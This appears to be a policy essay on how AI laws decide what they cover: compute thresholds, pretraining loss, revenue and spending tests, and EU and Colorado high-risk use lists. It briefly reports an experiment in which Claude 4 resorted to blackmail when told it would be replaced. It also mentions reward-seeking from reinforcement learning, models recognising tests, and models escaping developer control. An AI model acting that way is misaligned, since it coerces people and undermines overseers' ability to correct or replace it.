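Some developers use compute more efficiently than others, so regulators can't keep a threshold matched to capability just by lowering it on a schedule, as they could if all developers improved at the same rate. Suppose one developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods that make each operation as effective as three of a competitor's. The competitor would need 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to match that model, but it uses 1.5 × 10^26 and gets a weaker one. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP then covers the weaker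 model and exempts the stronger one, and no other threshold would cover only the stronger one.

In early 2025 xAI released Grok 3. The researcher Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, judged it only "somewhat better" than the best existing models despite ten times as much training compute. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes his explanation that xAI was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in algorithmic efficiency. It also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost Anthropic tens of millions of dollars to train, came close to matching GPT-4.5 even without its reasoning abilities. OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 as probably the largest model in the world.

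### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained to continue text. It may have learned every fact it needs for a hard problem and still make a mistake somewhere in a long solution. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the results, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

Small improvements on each step can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99 percent, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time. Real models also learn to notice and correct their errors, which this calculation leaves out.

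Epoch AI discussed the consequences for regulation in a 2025 analysis with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Their main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 at its highest setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that o1's additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

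OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer, so not all of the gain came from training. R1-Zero is a clearer case because DeepSeek published results from different points in the same training run. The model's score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

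In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and they thought it impractical to measure every later adjustment. They cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but wanted regulators to account for these when setting the threshold and testing models. Legislators took a broader approach that better suited later developments. Like California's law, a recital of the AI Act also counts compute used in activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment.

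Even when these operations are included, a reinforcement learning operation counts the same as a pretraining one, though it may add far more capability. This may matter less as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and thought it could soon make up most of the total. Models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning would then cross the threshold because of that training. But according to McCandlish, most of the 2026 Claude models were still below the threshold with this training included.

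### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A teacher's output can be much more informative than ordinary text, because it can include a probability for every possible next word, while text shows only which word came next. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. DistilBERT is far smaller than today's models, but large companies now use distillation routinely. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth.

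A student model's performance depends on the compute used to train it, to train its teacher, and to run the teacher to produce examples. Epoch AI notes that regulators typically count only the first. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 3 × 10^25, the student falls below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though much of its ability comes from a training run ten times larger.

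In a related method, one model writes text for another to learn from. EU rules count the compute used to generate this synthetic data, but President Biden's order, since revoked, did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied on text from GPT-4o, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Companies also use models to filter training data, build practice tasks and score attempts in reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI argues that the rules don't capture this work well.

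The omission does limited damage when the same company trains both models, because the teacher brings that company under the law. It matters more when the student belongs to someone else. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American labs and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Distillation is only one reason for the difference. Labs that follow can also copy proven methods, read researchers' blogs and steal secrets. A count of the follower's own computing operations would leave out those the leader used to find the methods.

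### Inference compute and tools

A model can also do more if its user lets it work longer. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can check its solutions. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. With the 700-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 100 attempts take 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a fifty-millionth of its training compute. Repeated attempts help much less if they all fail for the same reason, or if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

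None of the legal thresholds counts the computation a model uses when it answers. Ansari gives the hypothetical case of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass. With repeated sampling or longer reasoning, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might have the same capability. That model would be far below both the American and the European thresholds, and its developer wouldn't have had to hide anything or train it differently.

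Tools have a similar effect. Claude Code, a program that gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other software, makes the model much better at programming without further training. The same model can be used in many such programs, and its training compute is the same in all of them. Whoever builds such a program may have no connection to the company that trained the model.

Training still matters. A very weak model may have no realistic chance of solving a hard problem however often it tries, and reinforcement learning works best on a strong base model. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear where compute spending is highest. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability, and some of that difference arises only after release.

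### Would pretraining loss be a better measure?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by loss. Loss reflects what a training run achieved, so unlike a count of operations, it accounts for better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR employee making this point in a personal capacity. Much of the acceleration in AI seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so a limit based on loss would be better than one based on compute alone.

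Pachocki reports loss as log-perplexity, the average penalty for a model's predictions of each token in text it wasn't trained on. A lower number is better. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent. OpenAI measures this mainly on its own internal code.

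Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that loss has tracked a wide range of abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results. Loss has stayed informative since GPT-2, whereas individual benchmarks become useless once models score near the maximum.

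He expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI systems. These limits would be industry commitments, but a legislature could use the same measure as a legal trigger.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the same day as McCandlish's disclosure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The figures below come from IT之家's report on his essay, and the capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

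| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The losses are so close because loss is measured on the base model, before reinforcement learning. Two models that share a base have the same pretraining loss, however differently they are trained afterward. Pachocki had already listed this as one weakness of his measure, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

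Kaplan's examples come from the period when reasoning models were new, and the four OpenAI models cover only about an eighth of the range between GPT-3.5 and the model that excelled at mathematics. Over the wider range, loss and capability have moved together much more closely. Anthropic's data include an example, an unreleased model from November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the model's loss dropped sharply and that it scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available Claude model.

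Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining. Pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. He doubts that the fall in loss necessarily caused the leap in mathematical ability, since many other things were improving at the same time. Tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025, though it might have helped to anticipate the advances of 2026.

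Loss is also harder to compare between companies than the number of training operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of their curves. Microsoft made a direct comparison for its MAI-2 base model, which scored 0.819, but only because it had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data and already split text into tokens the same way.

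Kaplan also objects that companies might respond to a limit on loss by relying more on reinforcement learning. If the practice tasks reward the wrong thing, that training can teach a model to seek high scores rather than do what its developer wants. He notes that Anthropic's larger recent models did better on automated tests of misbehavior (Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better). But he adds that the models are also better at recognizing tests, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

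### 10^25 or 10^26?

Anthropic supported California's law in 2025 and described its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026, according to IT之家, it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish accepts that this would probably bring more Claude models under the rules, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he has no access to their figures.

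David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover startups. Falling prices partly support this objection. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations dates from 2024, and they cited research showing that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, renting chips for the same run now costs a little over $3 million, which many startups could raise. That figure excludes staff and experiments.

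But Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers. If "large" still means more than $500 million in annual revenue, a typical startup would be exempt whatever it trained. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that lowers the compute threshold for every developer. In California, for example, replacing 10^26 with 10^25 in the definition of a frontier model would extend the transparency and incident reporting requirements to small companies as well.

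In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the existing threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection is right, the threshold would soon cover many models, and it might be a bigger worry that it covers too many than too few.

McCandlish's statement gives reason to doubt the near-term figure. A forecast that extrapolates the growth of training runs will be too high if leading companies can make better models without larger runs. An earlier sign of this came in 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But one company's models can't refute a forecast for the whole industry, particularly when that company considers itself unusually efficient. Less efficient developers may cross the line with weaker models. Training runs may also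 start growing again, and Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place. By 2030, 200 models could exceed 10^26, most of them unremarkable by then, while more efficient developers produce dangerous models below it. The number of models a law covers indicates how much work it creates for companies and regulators, but not how many dangerous models it misses.

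### Can a better count repair the trigger?

The test is whether redrafting the trigger removes the gap, and the answer differs by cause.

| Source of capability | How current counts treat it | What redrafting could do |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | The count goes down while capability stays the same | Lower the number repeatedly |
| Reinforcement learning | Included, at the same weight as pretraining | Give it more weight, if anyone can work out how much |
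| Distillation and synthetic data | Partly included in Europe; the teacher's own training is usually left out | Add the teacher's compute where the developer knows it |
| Inference and tools | Not included | Very little, as long as the trigger counts only training |

Algorithmic progress is the easiest change to handle. If it were the only one, according to Epoch AI, policymakers could update the threshold periodically. The other kinds of compute are harder to account for because nobody knows how much capability each adds or how they interact. The value of reinforcement learning, for example, depends on the base model and on the quality of the scoring. A formula that weighted each type of operation correctly for 2026 might be wrong for 2027 methods.

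*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting all the compute that an AI company spends on making its models more capable, instead of counting each model's compute separately. It would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI, and it excludes activities that use little compute. Companies would then gain no advantage from moving compute between stages of training or between a teacher model and a student model. However, the proposal aims to slow progress rather than to identify dangerous models, and a company's total doesn't show which of its models needs attention. The total can also miss progress that comes from new ideas. Pachocki notes that researchers in his field have often overlooked simple insights for years, and finding one may take very little compute.

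Regulating inference would take a different kind of rule, one that has regulators watch how people use models after training. Ansari reviews twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting this use and finds that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use. That finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't too skilled. Checking millions of small requests also intrudes on users' privacy more than checking one large training run.

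The gap also reopened quickly. The 10^26 threshold dates from 2023, and within six months of California's law taking effect, Anthropic, one of the law's main corporate supporters, was asking for a threshold ten times lower. New York and Illinois have yet to start applying the original one. One such episode proves little, but Anthropic's reason was that methods had improved, and they are still improving. If efficiency does triple every year, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would offset about two years of progress. California's yearly review could keep pace with such progress, provided the legislature acted on the recommendations.

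Each cut to the threshold would also bring cheaper models under the law. Suppose again that efficiency triples every year and the price of computation keeps falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cited. A capability that costs $70 million to train this year would cost about $17 million next year, $4 million in two years and $1 million in three. A compute threshold lowered to keep covering that capability would soon apply to small companies and university labs, so it would lose one of the advantages that made compute attractive in 2024. Replacing compute with a perfect capability test wouldn't avoid this, since the same small companies could build the models it identified. Legislators could instead raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve, as the European definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, but then the law would stop covering models once considered dangerous, even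 though they would be just as capable.

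## Does a company's revenue show how much risk it creates?

If legislators lower a compute threshold as training methods improve, it eventually covers startups and university labs. They can prevent this by adding a test of company size, as California, New York and Illinois did with a $500 million revenue threshold. Only frontier developers above that threshold have to write a safety framework and assess the risk of a catastrophe. Revenue therefore determines which frontier developers must assess that risk, although it measures only what their customers pay.

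### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for targeting companies. Dean Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing it, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They want laws on advanced AI to focus mainly on large developers and less on models and uses.

They accept proxies in general, but they think training compute is a poor one and is getting harder to count. For example, developers often restart a failed training run from a saved copy, and a regulator has to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. A model above the threshold might also produce a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. A legislature could plausibly count the second model as a frontier model or leave it out, so the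 same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another.

A law could attach duties to dangerous behavior itself, such as a tendency to deceive users, instead of to a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure such behavior, and that a company would have a reason not to look for it if finding it brought new duties. They also doubt that rules on how models are used can address deceptiveness, because it arises during training and the customer who later deploys the model has little chance of noticing it.

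A rule aimed at the company can cover risks that don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a very capable agent has no information about making biological weapons but a weaker model at the same company does.

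Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, which works because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill it has already shipped riskier. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal controls fail, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution and depend on features such as its size.

Regulating the company would close part of the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed. California requires a safety framework only for frontier models, so Anthropic's can leave out the Claude models below the compute threshold. A company-wide duty could cover those models too. It could also require a developer to disclose any new capabilities it has found at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

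However, they propose a trigger based on spending rather than revenue. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also consider counting only spending on computation, or a hybrid in which training a single model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. They expect any such test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

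They admit that if dangerous capabilities became cheap, a company-level rule would miss dangerous models from developers well behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those developers, but they still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

### How revenue entered the state laws

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also set a dollar threshold, but it applied to the cost of training a model instead of the company's revenue. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones.

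SB 53 was meant as a response to the veto, and at first it used only compute to determine which developers it covered. In July 2025 an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy Committee, *SB 53* (2025), set out an amendment that added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening smaller startups. By September the threshold was $500 million. The committee's later report, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, lists the increase among changes that addressed opponents' concerns, along with dropping the audit requirement and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. These reasons concern cost and politics, and they don't imply that a developer earning $400 million is less dangerous than one earning $600 million.

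The same round of amendments made the definition harder to change. The July version let the Attorney General redefine a large developer by regulation from 2027, possibly using capabilities or money in place of compute. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, and the legislature must pass a new law to act on them. But even the July version barred the Attorney General from extending the definition to poorly funded developers or ones far behind the frontier. If such developers posed a substantial risk, the Attorney General could only report it and propose a remedy.

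The legislature knew that the smaller companies it left out might later create serious risk. In the statute's findings, as AGORA reproduces them, it mentions avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. It also accepts that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, as Cooley explains. It also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one. The March 2026 amendment removed both provisions and adopted California's revenue threshold. Lapowsky pointed out in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, written while the governor was still negotiating, that the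 change would exclude developers that had built powerful models but weren't yet earning much.

### Anthropic in early 2025

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows how a legal test based on the previous calendar year's revenue works for a fast-growing company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports the figures below, which show how California's revenue threshold would have applied to Anthropic if it had been in force from 2024.

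| Year | Revenue the test would count | Above $100 million? | Above $500 million? | Revenue earned during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $41 million | No | No | $386 million |
| 2025 | $386 million | Yes | No | $4.59 billion |
| 2026 | $4.59 billion | Yes | Yes | $16.29 billion by the end of June |

A $500 million revenue threshold would have excluded Anthropic for all of 2025. By the end of June, its revenue had reached $1.16 billion, more than twice the threshold, but the test would have used 2024 revenue until January 2026. The $100 million threshold in the July draft would have covered the company when it released its early 2025 models, but not while it was training them in 2024.

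The July analysis named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a modern frontier model. It also described an experiment in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail after researchers told it that they were about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Two months later, the legislature settled on a revenue threshold. If that threshold had been in force, it would have exempted Anthropic, which made both models.

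This is less damaging than it looks. The law might not have covered Anthropic anyway, since it's unclear whether any of its models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then. The law also took effect only in January 2026, when the revenue test did cover Anthropic. The leading American developers are now all above the threshold. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies that a $500 million threshold would cover. The lag still matters for the next company that grows as fast as Anthropic did.

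Measuring revenue over a shorter period would cover fast-growing developers sooner. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025) summarizes press reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $1 billion a year in December 2024. A test that multiplied the latest month's revenue by twelve would have covered the company at the start of 2025. It still wouldn't cover a developer that has no sales yet but may already be using a powerful model internally.

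Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computation in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Revenue is a poor measure of the risks that arise in this internal work, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model escaping its developer's control.

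### Open-weight developers

A revenue threshold can also exclude a widely used model. An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters, called weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying the developer. Suppose a company with $30 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. Two hundred hosting firms then sell access to it and earn $2 billion between them. The developer isn't required to have a safety framework because its revenue is below $500 million, and the hosting firms have no duties under the three state laws because they didn't train the model.

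If a large retailer owned the same company, it would count as a large frontier developer from the start, because the laws add in the revenue of affiliates under common control, whether or not that revenue comes from AI. The model, its users and the harm they could do would be the same.

New York's distillation clause was meant to reach some of these developers. Lapowsky reports that legislators had in mind companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly used larger models to train its own. One of her sources said that dropping the clause let China "off the hook". That may overstate the change, because under the old test a developer that distilled a model cheaply would still have counted as large only if it had spent more than $100 million in total.

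The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, has both weaknesses. It would require some companies to be able to shut a model down, depending partly on how much revenue the model has already earned. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that every new model would therefore start outside the law, even though he considers its first day the most dangerous. Models that people run from downloaded weights would stay outside it.

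### Spending as well as revenue

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, moves most of the weight from revenue to spending. Their June 2026 discussion draft had used the states' $500 million line. The July bill keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and creates two tiers above it, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
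|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing review by a licensed outside body of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has developers check these totals at the start of every month, so a fast-growing company could enter the large tier before the calendar year ends. Anthropic would probably have been in that tier by January 2025. It had earned at least $427 million in the previous two years. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computation in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, which implies roughly $2.4 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2025, about half of such spending went to training, research and internal use. If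 the share was similar in 2024, Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion that year on computation for development, not counting salaries.

Spending comes earlier than revenue because a developer has to pay for a model before selling it, but spending is harder to measure. Anthropic shares a single pool of computing capacity between customers and research. Its revenue from 2023 to 2025 adds up to $5.012 billion, so it would have passed the very large tier's revenue line by $12 million in January 2026. Its operating costs over those years came to about $16.6 billion, including the cost of serving customers and a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Whether $10 billion of that was development spending would depend on how accountants divided the shared costs. Regulators would face questions similar to those about which training operations to count.

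The bill also requires a developer to pass both thresholds in a tier, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion on a frontier model and sells nothing would fall outside both tiers. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though under the bill they should include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model for less, Congress would have to change the law to cover that company. The bill had not had a hearing by September 2026, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for one in November.

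### Silicon Valley Bank

American banking law shows what can happen just below a size threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which these rules applied automatically to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

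The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, put the blame first on the bank's managers rather than on the threshold, because they had failed to manage basic risks from rising interest rates and from depositors who could all leave at once. It then criticized the Federal Reserve's supervisors for being slow to see how serious the problems were as the bank grew and slow to make it fix the ones they found.

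The review also found that the way the Federal Reserve carried out the 2018 law, together with a change in supervisory policy, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It concluded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient. Congress had also let the Federal Reserve apply tougher standards to banks with more than $100 billion, so the $250 billion threshold alone didn't determine how the bank was treated.

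Size is a better trigger for regulating banks than revenue is for regulating AI developers. A bank's assets roughly indicate how much others could lose if it fails, but a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how many people its model could help someone kill. Silicon Valley Bank also had Federal Reserve examiners, some of whom had noticed its problems. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has no comparable supervisor under the state laws, so if the threshold is set in the wrong place, there is less other oversight to catch the risks it misses.

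### Revenue and the ability to pay

Defenders of revenue thresholds can accept most of this, because the thresholds were meant to identify companies that can afford safety measures, leaving compute to identify the models that might be dangerous. If a safety framework and its staff cost, say, $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 25 percent for one with revenue of $20 million. Representative Scott Franklin, who worked on the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar case for its tiers in a statement on Capitol Releases, saying that Congress shouldn't regulate every AI developer in the same way.

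Companies already calculate revenue for tax and accounting, and it involves fewer judgment calls than development spending. It also reflects how many people pay for a model, which matters for harms that grow with the number of users. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes that New York's old and new tests both cover the most advanced developers, which seems right for today's leading American companies.

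But revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay when investors cover a company's losses. In 2024 Anthropic had $386 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.98 billion, so it spent nearly $3.4 billion. A $5 million compliance program would have equaled about 0.15 percent of that spending. A startup that has raised billions to train a frontier model is in a similar position, whereas a small company that adapts someone else's model usually falls outside these laws already. Spending would therefore be a better measure than revenue even of ability to pay, which is the reason defenders give for using revenue.

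Ability to pay also justifies some exemptions better than others. California forbids every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Small companies can avoid making false statements at almost no cost, and few people would want to exempt them from an emergency order.

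It is hard to decide which developers should have to assess risk, because assessments cost money but are also how a developer finds out that its model is dangerous. California's law requires a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue to disclose which languages its new model supports and what the model is for, but not to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

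## Do lists of high-risk uses catch the uses that do harm?

Unlike compute and revenue thresholds, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses takes account of what people do with a model, at least in principle. Particular uses cause harm, so a trigger based on use should track harm more closely than the size of a training run does. How closely it tracks harm depends on how a law determines what a system is used for.

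### How the EU classifies a system

The AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machines for robot-assisted surgery. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is Annex III, the list of eight areas that includes employment and education.

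Each area contains only a few specific uses. Employment has two entries, one for recruiting and selecting people and one for managing them, including promotion, dismissal and monitoring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treats the list as exhaustive, so a system in one of the eight areas stays outside the rules unless it matches an entry. The draft does not bind the courts.

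Almost every entry applies to a system based on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system can be classified before anyone has used it. The European Commission distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which falls outside it. Two identical programs can therefore fall into different classes if their makers describe them differently. Adding a human reviewer makes no difference at this stage, since a recruiter who checks a ranking doesn't change what the ranking is for.

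A provider can still exempt a listed system under Article 6(3) if the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

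Software that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify for the exemption, for example, but software that scores them could not. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's performance, reliability or other personal traits. Ranking job applicants on their merits is profiling, so the maker of a program that does this can't use the exemption.

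These four conditions are proxies for risk, as is the list of high-risk uses to which they make exceptions. Article 6(3) is meant for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. But on the European Commission's reading, a system that meets one condition may count as safe enough even if some risk remains, and nobody assesses that risk separately. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule them and fine any that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

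The current text of Article 7, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, lets the Commission add a use to the list if that use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether the use has already caused harm and whether the people affected are vulnerable because of their age. The new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and only the European Parliament and the Council can add another area.

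### Postponement in Europe and repeal in Colorado

Companies don't have to comply with any of the EU's high-risk requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment from July, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It explains that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. The requirements will take effect on the new dates even if the other standards are unfinished, unless legislators postpone them again.

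Even then, the rules will not cover every listed system. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that system without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

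Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the repealed requirements: a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management program, yearly impact assessments, and a duty to report problems to the Attorney General within 90 days. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. Its main requirements cover decisions made from 1 January 2027.

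The new law imposes fewer duties, but its trigger is closer to the harm. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision, whereas the EU's trigger depends on what a maker declares before selling a system. National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists the seven fields these decisions fall in: education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services. A company that uses such a tool must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider it where that is commercially reasonable.

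Enforcement is uncertain. At both sides' request, a federal court has temporarily barred the Attorney General from starting enforcement. The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses can't plan around such a promise, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear.

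### The case for regulating uses

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a large Ford pickup with a small Fiat. The pickup is heavier and more powerful, but a line of pickups driven slowly and carefully down a city street is less dangerous than teenagers driving Fiats at 90 miles per hour. That is why speed limits apply to both. Similarly, a small model that helps decide who gets a hospital bed may do more harm than a huge one that never leaves a laboratory.

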